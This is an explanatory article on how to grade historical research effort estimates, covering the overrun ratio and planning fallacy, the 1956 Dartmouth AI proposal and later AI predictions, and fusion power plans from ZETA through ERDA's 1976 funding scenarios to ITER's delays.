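# The track record of research effort estimates, from the Dartmouth summer project to early Friendly AI plans

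## What a research effort estimate is and how to grade one

A research effort estimate is a statement of the people, money or time needed to solve a research problem. Scientists, company founders and officials have made such estimates for thinking machines, fusion power, cancer and self-driving cars. Many of the dates they named have passed, so anyone can compare the estimates with the results. This comparison is useful now because people who work on AI disagree about how much work remains before anyone can reliably control very capable AI systems, and some of them have estimated it in years.

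Estimates of the effort needed to keep AI under human control vary widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once gave itself four years to solve the problem. If Anyone Builds It's *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people) says that humanity could probably succeed with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that without retries even three hundred years of theory would very likely produce a wrong answer. Nobody can check these claims yet, but older estimates can be checked, and they offer some evidence on how far to trust the new ones.

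### Alignment, Friendly AI and AGI

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Engineers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out the behaviour line by line, so a system can do well in training and still behave badly in situations the training did not cover.

Friendly AI is the older name for most of the alignment problem. The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the term for a powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. This is a stricter requirement than alignment, since an aligned system could faithfully carry out a malicious user's wishes.

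Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work that people can do. Older texts often call this "AI". Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) also use "AI" this way in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, though they note that "AGI" would be less ambiguous. A chess program counts as AI today, but building one would not have fulfilled a promise to build a machine that thinks like a person.

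### What people mean by "ten years"

A forecast is the date or amount the speaker thinks most likely. A target date is when the speaker wants or needs the work done, whether or not that is likely. For example, *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* complains that little research comes with a plan for solving the problem in under five years, which is a deadline rather than a prediction. A conditional estimate holds only if a condition is met, usually a given level of funding. Sometimes an estimate is part of a pitch for money. Giving a deliberately low estimate to win approval or money is strategic misrepresentation, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) treats as a separate problem from honest optimism.

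Suppose the head of a laboratory tells a newspaper in 2000 that her drought-proof wheat will be "done in ten years", and it is ready in 2015. If she gave the date she thought most likely, she was wrong by five years. If a ministry had asked for the wheat by 2010, and she accepted that date as a goal while telling her staff the odds were about one in five, she missed a target, but her judgement of the odds looks fine. If she really said "ten years once we have forty people", but the newspaper cut the second half and the money for forty people came in 2005, she was exactly right. She may also have privately expected fifteen years but said ten because she knew no minister would pay for fifteen. In that case her public statement was false, but it would be a mistake to count it as bad forecasting, because her private forecast was correct.

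People who give estimates do not always know which of these they mean. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) describe a study in which software developers estimated the same programming task under the same instructions, and were then asked what they meant by their number. Of the developers, 37 per cent meant the time the task would take if nothing unexpected happened, 27 per cent the most likely time, 9 per cent a cautious figure that would very probably be enough, and 5 per cent a time they were as likely to exceed as not. The remaining 22 per cent did not know.

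Accuracy figures can mislead when they mix different kinds of estimate. In *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold asked for estimates of the most likely effort on 32 projects at a Norwegian software company, but often got something else. The six projects with estimates that really were of the most likely effort overran them by 11 per cent on average. Another seventeen had estimates closer to a plan or a price, typically with a safety margin added, and came in 8 per cent under. Without the margin, those seventeen would also have overrun by about 10 per cent, so the underlying judgments of the work were almost equally accurate in both groups.

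Even a sincere forecast can look biased when it is graded, because a job can run late by far more than it can finish early. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of a drive to work that most often takes 30 minutes. Traffic and accidents lengthen many trips, so only about 30 per cent take 30 minutes or less. The average is about 40 minutes, and a driver who wants to be 90 per cent sure of arriving on time should allow 55. If she forecasts 30 minutes every morning, meaning the most likely time, her forecast is correct, but she will be late on about seven days in ten and her trips will take a third longer than forecast on average. A modest overrun is therefore weak evidence of bias, but a project that takes five times as long as its leader thought most likely probably needs some other explanation.

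### The grading questions

The same questions apply to every estimate, whatever the field:

1. Who made the estimate, and what did they stand to gain from it?
2. What exactly did they promise?
3. With what people and money?
4. By when?
5. What happened?
6. Why?

The hardest part of grading an estimate is often establishing what it predicted. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found many too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to check because nobody said how accurate a reliable forecast has to be, whereas a 1972 forecast that the carbon dioxide concentration would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. Forecasters also rarely say how sure they are, which matters because someone whose predictions come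 true half the time has done well if she claimed 50 per cent confidence and badly if she claimed 90 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim. They would take it from the author's original text and ignore later clarifications, because people misremember their own predictions as better than they were. Secondhand accounts may also be unreliable, since Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI predictions to their sources and concluded that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known ones. Armstrong and colleagues also try to judge an old claim by what its author could have known. An estimate therefore gets two grades, one for whether it was accurate and one for whether it was sensible when the author made it, and it can pass one and fail the other.

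"What happened" also needs care, because a team can meet a deadline by delivering less. One of the three people who wrote the software study worked on a project of about 40 people with a fixed launch date. Changes to one system ran two weeks late, but the team still delivered everything on the launch date by cutting the testing. An outside survey would have recorded the project as on time. A record can also make a project look worse than it was. At the Norwegian company, one project's overrun fell from 50 per cent to 10 per cent once the researchers allowed for functions the team had added along the way.

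Armstrong and colleagues help explain why by distinguishing grind from insight. Grind is work where more effort reliably brings the goal closer. Project managers are often quite good at estimating it, at least for projects they aren't directly involved in. A problem that needs insight can't be solved until someone has a new idea. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics, where it is unclear how anyone would predict the date of a proof. Most large research problems require both, so an estimate can be good for the grind and worthless for the insight.

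### The overrun ratio

The overrun ratio is the actual time or effort divided by the estimate. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was exact, and a ratio below 1 means the work took less than estimated.

Suppose a team estimates that four people can solve a problem in two years. That is eight person-years, where a person-year is one person's work for one year. If the problem actually takes six people five years, or thirty person-years, the overrun ratio is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 for time and 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75 for effort. Both ratios are correct, so a grader has to say which one she is using.

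A ratio also lets us compare projects that have little else in common. *Intuitive Prediction*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), points out that development projects in different technologies may be easier to compare by percentage overrun than by cost. Asking about overruns rather than cost shifts attention from what is peculiar to the project to how realistic planners tend to be.

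An unfinished project gives only a lower bound on its ratio. If a team said "ten years" in 1990 and was still at work in 2026, its ratio is at least 3.6. Leaving such cases out makes the record look better than it is. For example, five projects might each have an estimate of ten years. Three finish after 10, 12 and 15 years, and two are still going after 30. The average ratio of the finished three is 1.23, but counting the other two at their lower bounds raises the average to at least 1.94. The median, the middle value of the five, is 1.5 however long the other two take, so it is a safer summary when fewer than half the projects are unfinished. A lower bound can also be too low to count for or against an estimate. An estimate of forty years made in 2000, for example, had a ratio of at least 0.65 by 2026.

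Projects that never got their funding are even harder to grade. Armstrong and colleagues class a plan as a conditional prediction that the goal will be reached if someone carries the plan out. Suppose a group asks for ten researchers for five years, which is fifty person-years, but gets two researchers for eighteen months. It has spent three person-years, so its ratio for effort is at least 0.06, which barely tests the estimate. Still, if the group also forecast that donors would pay, that forecast was wrong. And if hundreds of other people later spend thousands of person-years on the same problem without solving it, the original estimate of fifty looks far too low, whether or not anyone funded the plan.

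### Inside view, outside view and reference class

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar past projects did. Kahneman and Tversky used the name in their 1977 report, and other psychologists have since tested the idea experimentally. Buehler (1994) stresses that planners stay confident even though they know that the vast majority of similar projects ran late. Wishful thinking is part of the explanation, but Kahneman and Tversky observed that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

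They attribute the tendency to planners taking an inside view, which is an estimate that starts from the details and steps of the project at hand. An outside view starts from how a set of similar projects, called the reference class, turned out. (The 1977 report uses the terms "internal" and "external" approach.) The inside view tends to come out low partly because a planner who considers hazards one at a time sees that each is unlikely and can overlook how likely it is that at least one will occur. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. If there are ten independent hazards of this sort, each with a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

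*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes taking the outside view as moving a best guess toward the average of the reference class and widening the range of uncertainty toward the spread of that class. The size of each change depends on the class. If outcomes in the class varied widely, the forecaster may need a much wider range but only a small shift in her best guess.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* holds that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to give a realistic estimate when both are applied with equal skill, except perhaps for outcomes without any precedent. This exception is a concern for research, and so is the choice of reference class. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of sales of a new book, which a publisher could compare with the same author's earlier books, with books on the same topic or with hardback novels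 in general. A broader class supplies more data but resembles the case less closely. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares progress on alignment with progress on other hard problems at a comparable stage of effort, so the answer depends on which problems are included.

A deeper objection comes from the same 1977 report. Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of an effective cure for leukemia among predictions that are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant past data, so that the expert has only the case itself to go on. If research problems are generally like that, we can learn little about a new estimate from old ones. The overrun ratio partly avoids this problem, because the habits of people who estimate such work may well carry over from one field to the next, even though the number of years that a leukemia cure takes may have no bearing on any other problem.

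### Which estimates people remember

Famous failures are easier to recall than projects that finished on time. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of Napoleon, who expected to win his Russian campaign in 20 to 30 days, packed food for about 30 and came back after five months. But they consider it unfair to conclude from such stories that people are bad at predicting time, because so much everyday coordination depends on accurate predictions. Muehlhauser noticed that writers on long-range forecasting choose anecdotes to suit their argument, listing successful forecasts if they think it can work and failed ones if they think it can't.

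The well-documented estimates are therefore not a random sample, so they can't show how often research runs late. The bias may run in both directions, because a small team that gave up quietly may have left no estimate to find. Including projects that finished on time corrects part of the bias, and so does using studies that follow every project in a group, whatever its outcome.

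## The Dartmouth summer project of 1956 and the AI predictions that followed

People often misreport the most famous estimate in the history of AI. In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, wanted to bring together scientists who were working separately on intelligent machines. He wrote a funding request with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. The request gave the field its name. The four men promised much less than a thinking machine in one summer, although the popular story is that they expected to build one.

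### What the organisers promised

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten people. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would look for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The organisers thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if well-chosen scientists worked together for a summer.

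The organisers would have kept this promise by making real progress on language alone. They gave no date for a machine that thinks like a person, and they made the promise conditional on the group working together for the whole summer.

They also listed seven topics: using existing computers better, programming a computer to use language, networks of artificial neurons, measuring how much work a calculation takes, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thought. Their boldest claim was about the first. They conceded that present computers might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Armstrong and colleagues point out that the IBM 701, which Rochester had helped design, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes.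 Anyone who hoped to build AI on such a machine therefore had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

Each organiser added a statement of his own plans, and some were much more confident than others. Minsky hoped that by the summer of 1956 his model of a machine that explores problems inside its own picture of the world would be "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer". Rochester had worked on and off for about five years on how a machine could show originality. He thought either of two approaches would probably succeed eventually, but he did not know "how many years or generations it would take".

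An article by Hertog (2026) in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* shows how the story gets exaggerated in retelling. Hertog writes that McCarthy proposed to build an intelligent machine that could imitate the human mind, and she illustrates his optimism with the sentence about being close to programming. But Minsky wrote that sentence to describe his own project.

The organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, mostly for salaries of $1,200 for each of six academics and $700 for each of two graduate students. They expected IBM and Bell to pay their own people. The items listed in the request add up to only $13,000, so there is an error in the arithmetic or the copying. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. This was nearly as much per week as the organisers had requested.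 Morison called his offer "a modest gamble" on a field "still difficult to grasp very clearly".

### What happened that summer

The workshop ran from about 18 June to 17 August 1956. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs who came, mainly from notes that two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More, took at the time. McCarthy had told the foundation in May to expect eleven people, six of them for the full period. Two of those six never came, and only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. About twenty people attended at some point, many for a day or less. More's daily lists for two weeks in July have between three and seven names, with an average of 4.4. If those weeks were typical, the project got about 35 person-weeks of work, compared with 80 for ten people over eight weeks.

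The best work presented at Dartmouth was done outside the project. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology came for only a few days, but McCarthy called them the stars of the show in his 2006 account, *The Dartmouth Workshop*. With their colleague Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. They compared its output with records of students who manipulated strings of logical symbols by rule, without knowing what the symbols meant.

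The Dartmouth group never found a joint project. On 7 August McCarthy asked the others whether they would work on chess together, and Ray Solomonoff noted their answers. Shannon found chess interesting but doubted that it had much to do with AI. Minsky was firmly against it and preferred his own idea, a program that would prove geometry theorems with the help of diagrams. Rochester was willing to go along with McCarthy "if there is nothing better".

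Looking back, McCarthy blamed the foundation for giving only half the money, but he thought the main reason was that the participants had their own research agendas and kept to them. In an earlier recollection, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he added that the grant came through only in December, when most people had already made summer plans, and that he should have aimed for 1957. He also doubted that the group had spent all of the $7,500, so a shortage of money can hardly have been decisive. (He remembered asking for $15,000, which is a good reason to check the original document.)

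### Two grades for one proposal

The proposal is hard to judge a failure if read literally. Rochester took Minsky's geometry idea back to IBM and gave it to a new employee, Herbert Gelernter, who had a working theorem prover by 1959. McCarthy took the idea of processing lists of symbols from Newell, Simon and Shaw and developed it into the programming language Lisp, which he began in 1958. Ray Solomonoff wrote his first report on how a machine could learn patterns from examples, and this grew into a general mathematical theory of prediction. Together these may amount to a significant advance, although McCarthy described the direct scientific result as "meager".

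The condition also failed because the scientists never worked together for a summer, so strictly speaking, the estimate was never tested. But this does little to excuse the organisers, because their plan included getting busy scientists to drop their own work, and they misjudged how likely that was.

The proposal does much worse when judged by its authors' hopes. McCarthy had wanted a breakthrough towards human-level AI and admitted that he did not get one. Minsky had bet in a letter that the group would reach "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters" by the time the project started. In a 2006 interview that Hertog quotes, Ray Solomonoff said he thought McCarthy had expected them to "get something really going" by the end, and then burst out laughing. His 1956 notes list learning "how poor most thought in this field is" among the summer's benefits.

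The overrun ratio depends almost entirely on how the proposal is read. If it promised human-level AI in two months, the ratio is around 400, whether machines reached that level in the early 2020s or still haven't. If it promised a significant advance, the ratio can't be calculated, because nobody can say exactly when an advance becomes significant.

McCarthy seems to have based the two months on another summer study rather than on the difficulty of the problem. In *The Dartmouth Conference* he recalled hearing that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US military, had run a successful summer study on some defence topic. He thought that several people working full time on AI for a summer might make significant progress too. This was a sort of outside view, but its reference class was a single study of a different kind of problem.

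### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon and Newell were much bolder. On 14 November 1957, Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He and Newell published the talk as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon also expected that, within a "visible future", machines would handle the full range of problems that people had worked on (excerpted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He gave no date for that, but he made four other predictions for the next ten years.

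| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997 | About 4 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra that people had posed | About 3.9, if proving someone else's conjecture counts |
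| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date | None |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | False on a strict reading, partly true on a loose one | At least 6.9 on the strict reading |

The chess forecast is the easiest to grade. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, part of an online collection of AI predictions, puts the best programs of 1968 well below master level, so the forecast missed by a wide margin. At least one chess player expected it to fail. In a recollection on Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he says he laughed when he read the articles about the chess program behind the forecast, because he "knew too much about chess".

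The psychology forecast is harder to grade. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians such as Richard Bellman heavily criticized the speech. Most psychological theories never became programs, but much of psychology came to treat the mind as a processor of information, and a generous grader could call many of the resulting theories qualitative statements about programs. Simon's own interests also matter, because he and Newell had just built the kind of program they expected to take over psychology and were speaking to people who might adopt their methods.

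### A summer for vision and a generation for everything

In 1966, Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew up a plan for summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. They would work on separating objects from their background in July and start on naming them in August, beginning with simple shapes such as balls and bricks and moving on to everyday objects in more complicated scenes. People now often say the laboratory thought it could solve computer vision in a summer, which exaggerates the plan, much as retellings of the Dartmouth project exaggerate its aims.

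Still, the later stages were far too ambitious. Programs became good at naming everyday objects in ordinary photographs only in the 2010s, roughly 45 years later, so the ratio of actual to planned time is about 270 for a two-month plan. For the easy part, scenes of plain blocks, the ratio is perhaps 30, since programs could handle them by the early 1970s. Papert was also setting a target for a group of students, which is different from predicting that they would reach it.

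A year later Minsky wrote in a textbook, *Computation*, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. If a generation is thirty years, his deadline was 1997. The ratio of actual to predicted time is about 2, whether the problem was solved a few years ago or is still open in 2026. By this measure Minsky did twice as well as Simon and Newell did on chess, but both forecasts missed by about thirty years. His ratio is lower only because he allowed more time, so it makes sense to look at the miss in years as well.

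### Why an outsider did better

Armstrong and colleagues compare the Dartmouth group with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of AI's first prominent critics. They argue that by all reasonable measures the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable. Some of its members had built computers or programming tools, so they knew from experience what machines could do. The group had divided the problem into parts and noticed many of the real difficulties, such as the inefficiency of trying every possible answer and the gap between English and formal languages. They were used to making a simple model of a complicated problem and improving the model until it was useful. Computers already did mathematics that had seemed to need very clever people, and nobody had much reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder.

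In this account, the group went wrong by trusting human intuitions about which tasks are difficult. Things people do without effort, such as recognising a face or following a conversation, turned out to be among the hardest to program. The organisers also had an informal understanding of words like "abstraction". They could capture a little of it in a formal model, and they seem to have assumed they could capture the rest the same way.

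Dreyfus had no background in computing. In *Alchemy and AI*, which he wrote for RAND in 1965, he likened AI research to alchemy and predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. He saw the field repeating a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He also expected researchers to struggle with the ambiguity of language, the importance of context and the unconscious processes by which people recognise objects. Armstrong and colleagues consider him right on most of this, and often for the right reasons.

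Dreyfus's success is less surprising than some accounts suggest. He wrote ten years after the Dartmouth proposal and eight years into the ten that Simon and Newell had given for their predictions. By then there was enough AI research for him to take an outside view of it, whereas in 1955 there was almost none.

The Dartmouth group's expertise was also of limited use for this question. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a list, by the researcher Shanteau, of conditions under which experts tend to judge well, including repetitive tasks and available feedback. The organisers had plenty of feedback about writing programs for calculation, but none about how long it takes to make a machine understand language, because nobody had done it. By Shanteau's criteria, that is a good reason to expect a poor estimate, even from distinguished experts.

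They also judge the proposal too harshly by their own rule, which is to grade the most reasonable version of the original claim. They conclude that its predictions were "very wrong" because all the tasks were much harder than the organisers claimed. But the organisers claimed only that a summer could bring a significant advance on at least one task. The verdict fits the hopes behind the proposal much better than its wording. They do acknowledge that the full text doesn't read as excessively optimistic, and that a few more expressions of doubt would have made it close to ideal for its time.

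The more serious objection is that Dreyfus was wrong about the long run. He suggested that computers might already be near the limit of what they could do, that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines, and that they would eventually have to think about machines that weren't digital. By 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could point to digital computers that beat every human at chess, translated most passages understandably and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Chatbots have since become much better at dealing with the ambiguity and context that Dreyfus thought computers could not handle.

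Dreyfus's conclusion was false, because these chatbots run on digital computers. Much of his diagnosis was right, though, since he was mainly attacking programs that followed hand-written rules, whereas the chatbots learned from enormous numbers of examples. He later denied ever having claimed that AI's achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues rightly grade what he wrote in 1965.

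Dreyfus's skepticism about AI held up well over the next ten or twenty years but poorly over the next sixty. Simon was right that a computer would beat the world chess champion, but badly wrong about when. Someone in 1965 who accepted Dreyfus's account of the difficulties, but agreed with Simon about what computers would eventually do, would have predicted better than either of them.

Armstrong and colleagues think that outsiders' predictions are usually wrong, and people remember Dreyfus partly because so many of his came true. His record is therefore not a reason to trust outsiders in general. Close knowledge of the task, which Dreyfus shared with the more cautious insiders, may be a more useful guide. Rochester had spent years trying to get a machine to be original, the chess player knew how much there was to know about chess, and Dreyfus had thought hard about how people use language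 and recognise things. Perhaps this knowledge made it easier for them to see how much of the task the existing programs left out, though three cases can't establish that.

### Einsteins and Manhattan Projects

McCarthy later made a half-joking estimate. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates it to 1978 and quotes McCarthy as saying that success in AI would take 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's money. The quote is second-hand and the joke has often been repeated, so neither the exact numbers nor the year is certain.

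McCarthy's new estimate called for 8.7 scientists, slightly fewer than the ten proposed in 1955, but he now wanted some of the greatest physicists in history. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, so 0.3 of it is about $600 million. That is more than 40,000 times what he had asked of the Rockefeller Foundation, without adjusting for inflation. He also gave no date. Money can pay for routine work, but nobody knows when the next Einstein will appear. In 2006 McCarthy still thought that human-level AI needed new ideas and that nobody had a well-accepted, plausible plan for reaching it.

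## Fusion power and the date that keeps moving

McCarthy jokingly estimated the effort AI would require but gave no date. Fusion researchers have often given both, and in 1976 American officials published a separate date for each level of funding. Nobody has yet built a fusion power station, so the overrun ratio for any promise of one is only a lower bound.

### What a reactor has to do

A fusion reactor joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It has to be heated to about 100 million degrees, and at that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The plasma would cool if it touched a solid wall, so most designs hold it in place with magnetic fields. It must be hot enough and dense enough, and keep its heat for long enough, all at the same time.

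*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains how these three quantities determine the energy gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into the fuel. Q = 1 is breakeven, but a power station needs a much higher Q because it loses energy in generating electricity and uses some to run its own equipment.

Physicists often track progress by the "triple product" of density, temperature and confinement time. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) warn in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that this number can mislead. A plasma can have half the density if it keeps its heat for twice as long, but nothing makes up for a low temperature. For example, the American experiment MagLIF has reached a triple product that would be enough for breakeven at about 230 million degrees, but its fuel was at only 30 million.

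### ZETA and "twenty plus"

In January 1958 the physicist Sir John Cockcroft showed reporters a ring-shaped machine called ZETA at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory. It had heated deuterium to 5 million degrees and kept it off the walls for up to five thousandths of a second. It also gave off neutrons, which can be a sign of fusion. According to ITER's *Sixty years ago*, Cockcroft said under pressure from 400 reporters that he was "90 percent certain" the neutrons came from fusion, and the next day's *Daily Sketch* announced "A Sun of our own!" Peter Thonemann, who led the work on ZETA, would not say whether the neutrons came from fusion.

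Within months it was clear that Cockcroft was wrong. ITER's *Back to the future* explains that the neutrons appeared when hot gas escaped the magnetic field and touched the metal casing. The ZETA scientists published their retraction in May, according to Science Notes' *Today in Science History*. That month the prime minister told Parliament that the work might need many more years of research and development (Hansard, 1958).

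Time magazine quoted Cockcroft as saying that commercial fusion power "couldn't possibly be less than ten years" away, that it might take fifty, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess. This was more careful than the promise people often say he made, of commercial fusion in two decades. The same article noted that fusion would need more than 100 million degrees just to break even, twenty times what ZETA had reached.

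Being wrong once about the neutrons, at 90 per cent certainty, doesn't show that he was overconfident, but his forecast did worse. Counting "twenty plus" as twenty years, the overrun ratio was at least 3.4 by 2026. He had also given a range of ten to fifty years, and the upper limit passed in 2008.

### A date for every budget

The most careful estimate in the history of fusion is probably the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran the US programme at the time. ERDA's planners wanted a demonstration reactor, a working power plant that industry could copy. They said that need, national intent and funding were for others to decide, so they drew up five plans, which they called Logics.

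| Plan | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 until it runs, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I: steady basic research | Possibly never | No total given |
| Logic II: moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV: accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V: maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The total cost falls from Logic II to Logic IV because a faster programme pays its running costs for fewer years. Logic V costs more because it builds more large machines in parallel. The planners worked for the office that would spend the money, so they had a reason to make a bigger annual budget look like good value, but nothing in the plan shows that they skewed the numbers.

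The dates depended on research results as well as funding. Most of the plan relied on the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic machine that was then the leading design. With the same Logic III funding, the planners expected a tokamak power plant in 1995 if early results were very good and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If the physics results were poor, the planners would reassess in 1982, and they gave no date for a plant.

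Congress then made it a national goal, in *Public Law 96-386* (1980), to operate a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century", with an engineering test machine by 1990. Carter (1980) gave the date as 2000 in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308* and called the experimental results so far "highly encouraging".

The date in the law was a target, so it is a mistake to grade it as a forecast. Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980) reports that the Department of Energy, ERDA's successor, had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, found that twenty years was the most optimistic time frame Congress ever considered, and that in the early 1980s its committees also heard figures of forty to fifty years.

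### Did the money come?

The United States spent less on magnetic fusion than Logic III required. *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, a table from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, lists the spending for each year. Adjusted with the table's inflation figures, spending on magnetic fusion from 1978 to 1998 comes to about $4.6 billion in 1978 dollars, or 30 per cent of the required amount.

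The funding gap grew over time. In 1978 and 1979 the programme got slightly more than Logic II called for, but from 1980 its funding fell below that level. In 1988 Logic III needed $879 million and the programme got the equivalent of $196 million. In 1995 it needed $1,041 million and the programme got about $166 million. This ruled out every plan except Logic I, and ERDA had warned that at the Logic I pace a practical system "might never be built".

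There is a good case that nobody ever tested the 1998 date, because a cost overrun ratio of at least 0.3 provides almost no information about the estimate.

The reasons for the cuts also count in the planners' favour. The Department of Energy (1985) wrote that the goal of a working reactor by 2000 dated from the energy crisis of the 1970s and that there was now "less urgency". Rowberg reports that funding fell substantially from 1985 to 1988, and that the 1996 budget was 40 per cent below the department's request. If Congress cut the money mainly because it was no longer worried about oil, the cuts are weak evidence about whether the physics was going well.

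### Would the money have been enough?

The other reading is that the plasma would have delayed the reactor anyway. ERDA's own text gives some reason to think so. Typical tokamaks in 1976 had electrons at 1 to 2 keV (1 keV is about 12 million degrees), while a reactor needs about 10 keV. The planners set a date for a power plant before they knew how its plasma would behave. They wrote that theory predicted a significant change in how heat moves through the plasma above 1 to 2 keV, and the first machine able to explore this had started only months before.

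The plasma did turn out to be difficult. In the early 1980s researchers found that tokamaks lost heat faster as heating power increased, and physicists now attribute most of this loss to turbulence. A German group then found a way of running the plasma that roughly doubled the confinement time. This was lucky for the programme, but nobody could have scheduled it in 1976.

ERAB (1986), a report by the department's advisory board, warned that committing to the conventional tokamak too early might delay an attractive commercial reactor if another design proved better. More money might therefore have produced the wrong machine sooner. But Logic III included up to $2 billion for construction on alternatives to the tokamak, and a major purpose of a larger budget was to avoid relying on one design.

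Work abroad also weakens the funding defence. ERDA estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort, measured in person-years. If that share held and a person-year cost about the same abroad, the world had spent roughly $14 billion in 1978 dollars by 1998. That is close to the Logic III total, yet no demonstration reactor had been built. The comparison is rough, because national programmes duplicated each other's work and none could pay for the whole series of machines. The planners also expected foreign research to continue alongside their own.

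The effects of funding are also hard to separate from those of poor results, because Logic III expanded funding only "assuming that adequate progress is evident". A shortage of money certainly slowed the research, but poor results could have contributed to that shortage.

More funding would very probably have brought a reactor closer. But even with that funding, 1998 was only the middle of a ten-year range, and the range left out the case where the physics turned out to be unfavorable. A reasonable reader in 1976 should therefore have expected a later date. The cost estimate remains largely untested.

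ERDA's planners can fairly use the funding defence because they said in advance that their dates depended on funding, and described what would happen at lower budgets. (The Singularity Institute also made its plans for Friendly AI conditional on funding.) Someone who adds the condition only after missing the date deserves much less credit. Even for ERDA the defence is limited, because a reader who wanted to know when fusion power would arrive also needed a budget forecast, which ERDA declined to give.

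### ITER

ITER is a giant tokamak in southern France, paid for by the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and South Korea. It should show whether a plasma can produce much more energy than it takes in, but it will not generate electricity. Its members have kept paying as the cost rose, so a lack of money explains less of ITER's delay than of the American plan's.

ITER's first schedule put the start of operation in the mid-2010s, and a later one put it in 2025. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire : les startups privées sont-elles en train de doubler ITER* (2026) reports that in July 2024 ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, postponed first plasma to 2033 at the earliest. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) gives the new start as 2034, about 18 years later than first planned. If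 the partners expected ten years when they signed their agreement in 2006, and the 2034 date holds, the overrun ratio will be 2.8.

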